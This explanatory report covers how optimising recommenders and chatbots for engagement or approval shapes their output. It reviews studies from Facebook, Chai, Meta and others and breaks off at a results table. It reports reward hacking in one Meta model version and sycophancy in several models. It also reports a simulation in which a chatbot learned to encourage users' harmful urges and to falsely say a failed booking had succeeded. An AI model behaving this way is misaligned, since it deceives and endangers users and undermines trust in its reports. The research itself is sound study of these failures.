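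Falling engagement was another motive for Facebook's new ranking. Internal documents described in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) showed that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017 and that staff feared people would eventually leave. Facebook measured the new ranking's success in points for "meaningful social interactions". A like earned one point, an emoji reaction five and a significant comment thirty, however angry the comment was. Facebook then multiplied these points according to how the people involved were connected.

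In tests that August, time spent fell, the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly rose. Publishers and political parties also learned which posts earned points. One Polish party's social-media team estimated that the change had led it to increase its share of negative posts from half to 80 percent. Facebook's data scientists blamed the heavy weight given to reshares, and in spring 2020 the company reduced one part of that weight for political and health posts. Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend the fix if it materially reduced interactions. A spokesman told Hagey and Horwitz that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed.

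It is less clear that the change made the typical user worse off. Facebook's surveys in summer 2018 found that many people thought their feeds had got worse. But *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) cites an internal test in which the new ranking raised the number of highly satisfied users by 0.5 percent. It also cites a survey of 100,000 people that found no difference in general well-being between users with the recent changes and a group that had gone six months without them.

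For *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026) collected posts from public pages and groups that 1,115 American users followed. The political share of these posts rose sharply after the 2018 change, mainly because there were fewer non-political posts. The researchers counted what the pages and groups posted, not what Facebook showed in users' feeds.

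Time spent fell in this episode, so a bad metric can have side effects even when a company isn't maximising time. The number of messages a user sends to a chatbot is more like Facebook's comments than YouTube's viewing hours, and a quarrel increases both messages and comments.

### When a longer session is worth less

Even a company with no interest in profit could make this mistake. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform that tries only to make its users happy but can observe only what they do. It compares the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

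In the model, each person has a reflective side, which knows what the person wants, and an impulsive side, which reacts to the latest item. After each item there is a probability q that the reflective side is still interested. There is also a probability p that the item triggers an impulse to take one more, whatever the reflective side wants. Each item is worth v while the reflective interest lasts and nothing afterwards, and the time it takes would be worth W elsewhere. On average,

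items per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the items the person wanted. The second covers those they consumed after they would rather have stopped. Here are some invented cases with v = 2 and W = 1:

| Content | q | p | Items per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| More compulsive | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 6 |
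| More compulsive still | 0.90 | 0.90 | 19 | 1 |
| As compulsive as the user will bear | 0.90 | 0.91 | 20 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The last two rows have the same session length, but one user gains 20 and the other gains nothing. Both changes would do equally well in an A/B test that compared session lengths. If p rises any further in the compulsive case, visiting leaves the person worse off and they stop coming, so use of the platform climbs steadily and then collapses.

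Compulsive content isn't always worse for people, because tempting content may also be better content. Suppose v rises with p, from 2 when p is zero to 2.2 when p is 0.5. The user then consumes 11 items and gets a benefit of 11, slightly more than at the starting point. If v keeps rising at the same rate, the user benefits most when p is 0.5. Above that, sessions keep getting longer while the benefit falls.

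People in this model know how a visit is likely to go and stay away if it isn't worth it. Someone who overestimates a visit's value would keep coming back past the point where people in the model would quit. The model also leaves out habit, so today's session doesn't affect what a person wants tomorrow.

### Changing what people want

A recommender can also raise engagement by changing a person's interests. Suppose gardening videos hold someone for five minutes a day. Political videos hold them for only three minutes on the first day, but watching them builds the person's interest, so the time rises by a minute a day until it reaches ten. A system that maximises each day's viewing separately will always show gardening, for a total of 50 minutes over ten days. One that maximises the ten-day total will show politics and get 72 minutes, making the person more political without being instructed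 to.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), by Krueger and colleagues, calls an incentive "present" if some behaviour would improve a system's score, and "revealed" if training would lead the system to learn that behaviour. In the example, changing the person's interests improves the score over ten days whichever system is running, but the day-by-day system never learns to do it because its short-sighted training hides the incentive.

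In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose preferences changed in response to what they saw. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning for long-run engagement drove users' preferences toward a single spot, where they were easier to satisfy. A short-sighted recommender did the same to a lesser degree. The long-run system scored 35 percent worse than the short-sighted one on a measure that penalises unwanted shifts in preference.

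That measure compares users' preferences with how they would have evolved under random recommendations. The standard is cautious, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that it will flag some harmless changes, since people also acquire tastes they are glad to have. They also wrote that nobody had measured how much manipulative influence real recommenders have. The simulation shows that the mechanism works when users change according to rules that researchers chose, but it doesn't show how closely real people follow such rules.

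In the profit model, a company that looked only two weeks ahead failed to account for the users it was driving away. Training on longer-term results would correct that error, but it could also reveal the incentive to change what users want.

### What Twitter's ranking put in front of people

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared engagement on Twitter, now X, to what users said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users. For each person they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated the tweets in random order.

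The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings vary). They also expressed more hostility toward political opponents, by 0.24, and left readers feeling worse about the other side, by 0.17. Participants wanted to see tweets like the ranked ones very slightly more, by 0.06, but for political tweets they rated the ranked ones 0.18 lower. Twitter's own randomised tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked timeline.

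Ranking for engagement served people slightly better overall but worse on politics, where it amplified anger most. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and the audit measured people's reactions to single tweets, which may not last.

Milli and colleagues also re-sorted each person's twenty or so tweets by whether that person wanted more like them. The resulting timeline was happier and less angry, but also more one-sided. It dropped tweets from the reader's opponents and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the opponents stayed about as common. Ranking by approval instead of engagement can therefore show people less provocation and more agreement, which for a chatbot would mean more sycophancy.

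### How much use people would rather avoid

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports data on behavior roughly like the impulsive use in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. For a 2020 experiment, about 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their phone use. The experiment covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

For three weeks, the economists paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of these apps. The group cut back by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent. They still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. This is evidence of habit, because using the apps less for a while made people want them less later.

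Another randomly chosen group could set daily time limits that they mostly couldn't override on the spot. Without being paid to, 78 percent set limits that constrained their use and kept them until the end of the experiment. Use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent. People were willing to give up $4.20 on average to keep the feature for three weeks, which they would have no reason to do if they had no trouble stopping on their own. Participants in the control group also underestimated their future use, though only by about 4 percent, which suggests that the naivety in DellaVigna and Malmendier's pricing theory may be only slight in this setting.

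Allcott and colleagues combined these results in an economic model and estimated that self-control problems, amplified by habit, accounted for 31 percent of use, or 48 minutes a day. The effect varied widely, so a company that looks only at average use will miss the people most affected. According to their later policy brief, *Digital addiction* (2026), such problems added less than ten minutes a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent.

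People can overuse a product and still be better off with it. In the table above, the person with p at 0.80 consumes 4 of 14 items (29 percent) unwillingly but still benefits overall. The 2026 brief estimates that overuse costs American social media users about $20 billion a year, while estimates of what a single platform is worth to them range from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year. Cutting back modestly improved the paid group's score on an index of well-being, mostly through better concentration, but had no significant effect on happiness, depression or anxiety.

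The participants had volunteered, the pandemic had just begun, and surveys walked people through setting their limits, which probably increased the effect. The experiment changed people's incentives and tools but not the feed, so it can't show how much of the overuse came from ranking. In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a case the brief describes, a court went further in March 2026 and found Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms.

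### The case that companies already correct for this

Platforms have commercial reasons to avoid content that people regret, and longer use often reflects value. The strongest evidence comes from experiments that ran long enough for the results to reverse.

Cunningham and colleagues based their review on public and leaked documents and a workshop whose participants included staff from seven large platforms. Ranking by predicted engagement raises retention compared with a chronological feed. They found that retention rises further when platforms add measures of quality. Participants said that adding some surveys about individual posts has the same effect, but there is no clear public evidence for this. Five of the seven platforms said they already used such surveys.

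Platforms typically decide whether to launch a change after one or two weeks of testing, which can be too short to show that better content increases use. Facebook kept a random group of users on a ranking that lacked some quality measures, mostly ones that demoted clickbait and pages stuffed with advertisements. After a month these users were seeing about 0.4 percent more posts than others, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, watch time fell 0.5 percent in three weeks, but within three months it had risen above that of users without the change.

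Pinterest, where people browse and save images, has recently tried to account for long-term engagement in training. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, looked for behaviour on a single day that predicted whether an occasional user would become a regular one. They started with people active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4 percent were then active at least three days a week for the next two weeks.

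Wang and colleagues found that clicking a lot and skimming many topics predicted a lower chance of becoming a regular user, once they adjusted for how much each person had seen and for that person's usual behaviour. Without those adjustments, the same habits predicted a higher chance. Saving images and exploring related ones in depth predicted regular use even after the adjustments. How people engaged mattered more than how much they saw, although the predictions were only moderately accurate.

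Pinterest then trained its ranking on these deeper signals and on a penalty for images that people opened and abandoned almost immediately. The first version used a one-second cut-off for everyone. Overall figures for the home feed improved, but retention and engagement worsened among less frequent users. A second version with a shorter cut-off for those users raised successful sessions by 0.16 percent and total time by 0.35 percent in a month-long test.

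This improves on counting clicks, but Pinterest still judged the result by time spent, sessions and active users. Longer sessions also went with quicker returns. People who stayed past 20 minutes came back about 2.7 hours sooner, at the median, than those who left earlier. Either enjoyment or habit could produce that pattern, and Wang and colleagues point out that the comparison is observational.

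Tuning for retention corrects for content that drives people away. It does nothing for the participants in Allcott and colleagues' experiment who used apps for longer than they wanted, because those people stayed. The correction also requires many users and a long time. Seewa AI had nearly 400 users, so half a percent of them was two people. A developer of that size could not detect the effects that changed YouTube's mind, and Seewa AI had existed for much less than two years.

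### From choosing items to writing replies

Some chatbot products contain the same kind of recommender, such as character leaderboards and best-of-N selection. The evidence that engagement and stated preference can diverge applies fairly directly to these. But none of these studies varied how a platform charged, so they are about what happens after a company chooses a metric, and provide little evidence on whether charging by the minute leads it to choose a bad one.

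Some of the harm on social media depended on an audience. Angry posts spread on Facebook because people reshared them and argued in the comments, whereas a conversation with a companion chatbot is usually private. Each chatbot reply also costs the company more in computing than showing another post in a feed.

In other ways, the same pressure can shape a chatbot more than a recommender. A recommender can choose only from what people have made, and the Polish party had to learn what Facebook rewarded and change its posts. A language model writes a new reply for one person, using what that person has just said. Kleinberg and colleagues remarked that the crisps comparison works less well once the host can engineer each crisp to maximise how many the guest eats. They were describing platforms with a vast number of posts to choose from, but the engineered crisp is an even closer match for a system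 that writes each item itself.

A chatbot user can also ask for short answers or say that the flattery is annoying. This is easier than using a settings menu. On feeds, at most a few percent of people use the controls for adjusting what they see, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

Unlike a recommender system, a chatbot can also respond when a user says they are leaving. Someone closing YouTube may see one more thumbnail, but YouTube chose it before they decided to go. When a user types "goodnight" to a companion chatbot, it will answer, either with "goodnight" or with a question that keeps them there.

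## What happens when a chatbot is tuned for longer conversations?

Microsoft released XiaoIce, a chatbot for casual talk, in China in 2014 and judged it partly by how long people talked to it. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (2018) defined the target as conversation-turns per session, the average number of turns in one sitting, and paired it with the number of active users. XiaoIce averaged 23 turns per session, according to *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018), and its longest session in China ran to 7,151 turns over 29 and a half hours. The article presented sessions like this as a sign of XiaoIce's value to users, but the number of turns doesn't show whether someone who talks to a chatbot for more than a day is enjoying it or is unwell.

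XiaoIce's designers knew that counting turns over a short period could mislead them. Bland replies that invite an answer can keep a session going, but few people want to return to a bot that always replies this way. Useful skills often shorten sessions, because people finish their tasks faster. Microsoft therefore averaged session length over one to six months. The longer period only partly solves the problem, because people who leave stop adding sessions to the average. If a bot drove away everyone except its most talkative users, its score would rise, and Microsoft would see the loss only in the number of active users. *Neural Approaches to Conversational Information Retrieval* (2022), a survey, notes that other information systems treat turns per session as a short-term signal and sessions per user as the long-term one.

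Researchers soon considered using conversation length as a reward in training. Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, put chatbots online and collected about 46,000 pairs of user messages and replies. They designed 30 possible rewards, such as laughter, positive sentiment and conversation length, and compared them with users' votes on individual replies. Replies that users had voted up did not score higher on conversation length, so the researchers left it out of the rewards they trained on.

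The researchers also found that a chatbot can easily exploit a reward for behaviour that sounds harmless. When rewarded for asking questions, a chatbot trained with one method produced almost nothing else, including "where did you say to me?" Penalising drift from the original model, as the KL term in the training formula does, kept the language plausible. Even so, the 80 people who tested the chatbots rated none of the trained ones above the original for overall quality.

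### How Chai selected for continuation

Chai Research runs an app in which chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) described in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* how the company tuned these chatbots for engagement. They started with GPT-J, an open language model with six billion weights, and fine-tuned it on novels because training on ordinary dialogue had made its replies dull.

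The labels for the reward model came from the app's logs, so nobody had to judge the replies. If a chatbot sends ten replies and the user stops writing after the tenth, the simplest version counts the first nine as engaging, because the user answered them, but not the tenth. A stricter version counts a reply only if the user sent at least two more messages after it, so it also excludes the ninth. The stricter version worked better in live tests, but requiring four or eight messages did not help further.

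The reward model learned to predict this label from a reply and the text before it. Chai used versions of GPT-2, an older language model, the smallest of which had 124 million weights. In its best setting, the reward model's input was only the last 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words, which gave almost no indication of whether the user had been there for ten minutes or six hours.

Chai then used best-of-N selection, settling on four drafts per message as a compromise. Drafting sixteen replies instead of four lengthened conversations by another 14 percent but quadrupled the inference cost. Adding an artificial delay of one second shortened conversations by 3 percent.

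Each tenfold increase in the number of training examples added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while a tenfold increase in the reward model's size added 5. With 24 million examples, conversations were about 50 percent longer than without a reward model. If the same trend held for smaller datasets, the gain would vanish at roughly 26,000 examples. Seewa AI, the one-developer site with around 5,000 messages, would be well below that, so a small company would struggle to copy Chai's method using only its own logs.

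### Longer conversations or more returning users

Chai ran an A/B test of each reward model and tracked mean conversation length for at least twelve hours. The most informative test lasted a month and gave separate groups of new users one of four versions, three with different reward models and one with none. The first reward model predicted whether the user would keep writing, the second predicted whether the user would accept the reply without regenerating it, and the third predicted both.

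| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention at day 30 | Messages on day 30 (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% | +39% |
| User does not regenerate the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% | +29% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% | +52% |

Selecting for continuation produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention. Selecting replies that people were willing to accept barely lengthened conversations but produced twice the gain in retention. Each retention figure has a margin of about 4.5 points. If these margins are standard errors, the gap between these two methods is about twice its own standard error, which is decent but not overwhelming evidence of a real difference. The gap between acceptance and the combined signal could easily be due to chance.

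The last column multiplies the changes in length and retention to estimate how many messages a group of new users would send on day 30. The estimate holds only if those who remain start the same number of conversations a day. A company paid per message would earn the most with the combined signal, and would choose continuation over acceptance if it could use only one.

If we use the profit model's invented $15 fee and $2.40 computing cost, and let retention stand in for renewals, the combined signal would raise a subscription seller's earnings from that group at day 30 by 26 percent, compared with 24 percent for acceptance and 7 percent for continuation. Both companies would therefore choose the combined signal, but their different pricing would lead them to rank the two simpler signals differently. The subscription seller would lose very little by ignoring continuation.

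Screening models by conversation length could matter more than how a company charges. Chai normally ran a retention test only when a reward model had beaten the previous best on conversation length. Under that rule, it would have dropped the acceptance model, which had a gain of 3.6 percent, before measuring how many people came back. A subscription company that followed the same procedure could select models for longer conversations against its own interest.

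Chai sold subscriptions and limited users who didn't pay to 70 messages a day. So many of them reached that limit in a single conversation that it caused a spike in the data. As with other capped free tiers, conversation length was tied less closely to income than if Chai had charged for every message, but Chai still tuned for longer conversations.

Its measure of length also left out the heaviest use. On 25 October 2022 the app recorded 531,044 conversations. Half had ten or fewer messages, but 1.2 percent had more than 500 and 0.1 percent had more than 5,000. A few very long conversations make the average length unstable, so Irvine and colleagues counted only conversations of up to 100 messages. This is statistically sensible, but it means the reported gains don't cover the roughly 6,000 conversations that day with more than 500 messages, where dependence would be most likely to show.

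The preprint is unfinished. Some results are still written as "X%", one table appears twice, and the text contains a reminder to add an explanation. The month-long comparison is complete and comes from randomised tests, though the company that sells the app ran them. Irvine and colleagues did not measure sycophancy or wellbeing, or report how the selected replies differed from the rejected ones.

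### Meta's fifteen versions

Meta has since tuned chatbots for engagement on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, where people can create characters and talk to them. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the underlying model, built from Meta's language model Llama 3.1 between January 2024 and April 2025. Meta launched the product publicly in July 2024, after seven versions.

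Nie and colleagues measured engagement in two ways. Breadth is the average share of periods during the test in which a person used the characters at all. Depth is the average amount of use among people who used them at least once, though they do not specify whether they counted messages, minutes or something else. Depth can rise without anyone talking more. If nine people send 10 messages each and one sends 100, the average is 19. If three of the light users leave, the average rises to about 23. Breadth would fall in that case, so readers need both measures to interpret a change in either.

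After the launch, Meta compared each new version with the existing one in a seven-day A/B test. Seven of the eight improved on both measures, raising breadth by up to 8.8 percent and depth by up to 19.4 percent. Some of the gains came from pictures rather than better conversation. Letting users request pictures raised breadth by 1.7 percent. The next version, in which characters also sent pictures unprompted, included other changes too and raised breadth by another 2.1 percent.

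Unlike Chai, Meta relied mainly on paid annotators, who read two replies to the same message and picked the more engaging one. Meta trained a reward model on their choices and used it to guide the reinforcement learning. Nie and colleagues considered users' behaviour too noisy to be the main reward, but the annotators' choices were also hard to predict. By the end of 2024, the reward model matched their choices 65 percent of the time in live chats, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

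Meta used people's behaviour to choose training examples. One model predicted whether a user would continue the conversation within 10 minutes, and another predicted whether they would give a thumbs-up. The system drafted several replies to messages from real conversations, scored them with the help of these predictions, and kept the highest-scoring ones for fine-tuning. The predicted chance of another message therefore influenced which replies the chatbot learned to imitate, but it was never the direct target of reinforcement learning. Meta still selected for engagement at every stage, because annotators chose the more engaging replies and the company used engagement to judge each new version.

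This training went too far with version 12. Its replies to users' messages beat those of the previous version 70.7 percent of the time when the reward model scored them, compared with 50 to 65 percent for successful versions. On messages from internal testers, they won only 43.7 percent of the time. In the live test, breadth hardly moved and depth fell by 2.9 percent. The chatbot had learned to score higher with the reward model without becoming more engaging, which is reward hacking. Meta responded by keeping these win rates below 65 percent in later versions.

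The A/B test detected this failure because engagement fell. A version that raised engagement by making people feel guilty about leaving would pass the same test. A seven-day test is also too short to detect a slow loss of users. Total engagement grew during the nine months after launch, but Nie and colleagues acknowledge that the models did not cause all of the growth.

In a small study, the models that predicted users' behaviour were unsuitable as direct rewards. They could score a reply by the kind of conversation it came from, such as romantic roleplay, rather than by its quality. They also gave too much weight to the user's mood in earlier messages. The thumbs-up model was also biased toward flattery, because people often gave a thumbs-up as they said goodbye.

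Training also sharply increased the chatbot's emoji use in versions 11 and 12, and Meta changed its annotation guidelines and data to bring it down. In one experiment, the average number of emojis per reply rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps even though Meta hid emojis from the reward model, because the chatbot copied and amplified the style of earlier messages. A chatbot could amplify affection or alarm in the same way, although Meta did not test this.

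When Meta used low reward scores to select difficult conversations for training, it got four times too many roleplay and romantic ones, because longer conversations tended to score lower regardless of quality. Meta changed the selection method, but the episode shows that a technical choice can unintentionally shift a chatbot's training toward romance.

Some changes probably made the characters better to talk to. From the first version to the last, the share of preachy replies fell from about 25 percent to under 18 percent, and unnecessary refusals on user messages fell from over 20 percent to under 5 percent. Replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45 to 60 percent, which could reflect warmth, flattery or both. Nie and colleagues did not report testing whether the chatbot agreed with users who were wrong, or measuring how users fared.

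### Training against users who can leave

Chai and Meta needed large numbers of real users to find out which replies kept people talking. Peng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO*, trained a chatbot against simulated users. The team, at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the technology company Tencent, collected 3.4 million conversations between 250,000 players and characters in an online game. They trained one language model to imitate the players and to begin each message with a marker showing whether the simulated player would continue or leave. The length of its conversations correlated fairly well with that of real players' conversations (0.74, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

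The chatbot received a higher reward when the simulated user was less likely to leave. The user also became harder to please as training went on. To stop the chatbot from chasing only the next message, the researchers played out several possible continuations of each draft reply and combined the results:

total reward = 0.3 × immediate reward + 0.7 × average reward at the end of the continuations

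Suppose a joke has an immediate reward of 0.9, but the user usually loses interest afterwards and the average reward at the end is 0.3, giving a total of 0.48. A question about the user's day might have an immediate reward of 0.7 and an average of 0.8 at the end, for a total of 0.77, so the chatbot learns to ask the question. The system took into account about five future exchanges early in a conversation and almost none near the end.

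Looking further ahead can also reveal an incentive to change what people want, as in the recommender example with gardening and politics. The chatbot had little opportunity to do this here, because training conversations lasted at most ten exchanges and the simulated user's weights stayed fixed.

Conversations with simulated users grew from 3.91 to 5.23 exchanges. Five human experts then held 20 conversations with each chatbot without knowing which was which. Their conversations grew from 4.53 to 4.95 exchanges, but their ratings of how engaging the chatbot was barely changed, going from 2.79 to 2.77 on a four-point scale. Peng and colleagues reported that the average human score rose from 3.24 to 3.36, but that average included conversation length. Without it, the average rose from 2.92 to 2.97.

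The experts' ratings did not get worse either, and the extra talk may sometimes be worth having. In one example, a simulated user wishes that the world would blow up. A chatbot with simpler training responds with a joke and later falsely claims to know the user's office address, and the user leaves. The new chatbot asks what happened, the user describes a week of overtime, and the chatbot offers tips for getting through the day. Peng and colleagues had also instructed the chatbot not to use empty phrases to hold on to users, so they expected that a reward for staying could encourage such tactics. Their results don't show what the same reward would produce without that instruction.

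### Long sessions and repeat visits to Zo

People who have long conversations with a chatbot aren't always the ones who come back most often. In *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor*, Brinkman and Grudin (2024) examined the complete chat logs of 2,000 people who used Zo, a chatbot that Microsoft ran in North America from 2016 to 2019. The 10% of users with the longest average sessions had fewer sessions than others, and the 10% with the most sessions had shorter ones.

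Brinkman and Grudin suggest that Zo's poor memory may have disappointed people, who could confide in Zo one day and find that it remembered nothing the next. But the pattern could also arise without that disappointment. A person who tried Zo once and talked for two hours has an average session of two hours. A regular user is unlikely to have an average that high, because their shorter sessions bring it down. The group with the longest average sessions will therefore contain many people who visited only a few times, whatever effect long sessions have.

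Judges read the logs and sorted users by why they seemed to be talking to Zo. Those looking for friendship averaged 12.2 sessions of 22.8 exchanges each, and those who treated Zo as a girlfriend averaged 10.2 sessions of 40.4 exchanges each. Users who mainly wanted its games and other skills averaged 3.3 sessions of 7.5 exchanges each. People who wanted a relationship talked longer and returned more often, so a company that selected for either measure would tend to favour them.

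People who did little but swear at the chatbot Zo had higher than average engagement, and when it stopped answering them for a while, they usually got angrier and kept writing. Zo predates large language models and could retain little of a conversation, so its usage figures may not apply to companion apps that remember their users.

### What the selected replies contained

Tuning a chatbot for longer conversations works. Chai and Meta lengthened use in large randomised tests, and Peng and colleagues did so in a small trial with human testers. None of these studies measured whether the replies that lengthened use were more sycophantic, were more emotionally intense or made the conversation harder to leave.

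*Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023) used 3.1 million replies from BlenderBot, a research chatbot that Meta had opened to the public, to train reward models on several signals. One model predicted whether the user would reply at all, which was also the simplest of Chai's labels. The system used best-of-N selection, drafting 20 replies to each message and choosing the one the reward model scored highest. Crowd workers compared the chosen reply with BlenderBot's original, and a language model checked both for unwanted qualities. The language model's labels agreed with the researchers' own more than 90 percent of the time.

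| How the system chose a reply | Controversial | Unfriendly | Wins minus losses against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original BlenderBot | 17% | 9% | n/a |
| Most probable wording | 16% | 7% | +3 points |
| User likely to reply | 24.5% | 12.5% | −1 point |
| User likely to write at least 20 words | 17% | 12.5% | +12 points |
| User likely to react with joy | 8.5% | 6% | +9.5 points |

Choosing responses that users were likely to answer made the chatbot more controversial and unfriendly, and crowd workers liked it no better than the original. Pang and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have provoked people into answering. Choosing responses likely to get a joyful reaction halved the share of controversial responses, although avoiding controversy can mean avoiding serious subjects that a user wants to discuss.

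The percentages appear to be based on about 200 replies per system. If so, selecting for a response from the user produced about 15 more controversial replies and 7 more unfriendly ones, though the increase in unfriendly replies could be due to chance. Information-seeking replies also rose, from 32.5 to 47.5 percent, but choosing the most probable wording raised them to 43 percent, so most of that increase had little to do with keeping the user in the conversation.

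Selecting for long answers from users produced as many unfriendly chatbot replies as selecting for any answer, yet crowd workers preferred the resulting chatbot to the original by the widest margin. A signal based on how much people write can therefore improve a chatbot in some ways while making it ruder.

Pang and colleagues didn't test the selected replies on live users, so they couldn't tell whether the provocative ones kept people talking. Chai ran live tests with the same kind of label, on an app people use for friendship and romance, but published no comparable analysis of its replies.

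## What do chatbots learn from users' approval?

The signals in those tests mostly measured whether people kept writing. Companies also record whether people liked a reply, using thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, hearts, ratings and choices between two drafts. A company can collect this feedback whether it charges by the minute, sells subscriptions or gives its chatbot away. If learning from approval is enough to make chatbots flatter people, changing how companies charge would leave much of the flattery in place.

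### People prefer a chatbot that takes their side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared how often 11 language models and ordinary people endorse what someone has done or plans to do. On 3,027 requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39 percent of the time, and the models' rate was 48 percent higher. In 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time. They also endorsed 47 percent of a third set of actions, which included deception and lawbreaking.

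Cheng and colleagues summarize this as 49 percent more endorsement than people give. The figure seems to be in percentage points, since it matches the average of the three results and the human rate on the Reddit posts was zero.

The researchers then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that did one or the other. The flattering chatbot endorsed people about as often as commercial models do.

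Participants rated the flattering replies 9 to 15 percent higher for quality and rated their likelihood of returning with similar questions 13 percent higher. In the live chats, flattery also made people feel 25 percent more in the right and 10 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Neither a warmer tone nor telling people that a human had written the reply significantly changed these judgments.

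An earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), gave figures of 50 percent and 1,604 participants. The published version added the experiment on human and AI authorship, and its other results are almost the same.

The percentages compare average ratings on a seven-point scale, so they don't mean that 13 percent more people would return. Cheng and colleagues didn't track whether participants came back, and despite the word "dependence" in the title, one conversation can't show whether a person would find it hard to stop. They also compared the flattering chatbot with one that disapproved of what people had done. They had no neutral version, because people often took neutral replies as approval. A chatbot that disagreed more tactfully might have been rated higher.

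### How training amplifies a preference for agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on people's preferences makes a chatbot more sycophantic. They use the word narrowly, for agreeing with a false belief that the user's message reveals. In terms of the reward model's score r and the drift penalty β, the ideal result of training multiplies the probability of each reply by a factor that grows with its score:

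new probability ∝ original probability × e^(r/β)

Agreement becomes more common if and only if agreeing replies get a larger average factor than corrections. In the invented cases below, all agreeing replies have the same score, and so do all corrections.

| Agreement before training | Score of agreement compared with correction | Drift penalty β | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 point higher | 1 | 40% |
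| 20% | 1 point higher | 0.5 | 65% |
| 20% | 1 point lower | 1 | 8% |
| 1% | 1 point higher | 1 | 3% |

A lower penalty lets training push the model further toward whichever answers score higher. In the last row, the model hardly ever agrees with a false belief, so training has little agreement to amplify. This protects answers about well-known facts better than advice about a quarrel, where the model may already take either side.

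The difference in scores comes from the people who compare replies, but a majority in favour of agreement isn't enough to create it. Suppose raters compare one agreeing reply with ten corrections of the same mistake. Sixty percent prefer agreement to each of nine clumsy corrections, but 99 percent prefer the tenth correction, which is unusually good, to agreement. Under the standard reward model, agreement then scores 0.41 higher than each clumsy correction and 4.60 lower than the good one. On average it scores 0.09 lower than the corrections, so training would make agreement less common. If a chatbot sometimes corrects people very well, training can therefore reinforce those corrections instead of agreement.

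Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, such as a wrong answer the user thinks may be right. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. Best-of-N selection then made a chatbot more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the others.

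So training would have favoured the truth on most of these questions. However, these questions had answers that a rater could look up, unlike the personal conflicts in Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

Shapira and colleagues also derived a correction that subtracts points from replies that agree with a false belief. In the first row of the table, subtracting one point would keep agreement at 20 percent. They proved that a penalty of the right size prevents agreement from increasing while changing the training result as little as possible otherwise. They have not trained a chatbot this way, and the method depends on reliably detecting agreement, which is often only implied.

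One of their conjectures is that users' ratings, such as thumbs and hearts, should produce more sycophancy than paid annotators' ratings do. Annotators usually judge replies to someone else's message, while users judge replies to their own, and people may favour replies that match their own beliefs. Nobody has yet tested this directly, but if it is right, a company could make flattery worse by replacing paid annotators with free ratings from its users.

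### Training on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) simulated a company that repeatedly trains a chatbot on such ratings. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already gone through safety training, and other language models played the users. In each round, the simulated users talked with the chatbot and rated its replies. The researchers then trained it to write more replies like those in the best-rated conversations and fewer like those in the worst-rated ones, and used the new version in the next round. They continued until the ratings stopped rising.

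| Setting | What the simulated user rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful urge, such as drug use or violence | To encourage the urge |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing that the booking tool had failed | To say the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip |
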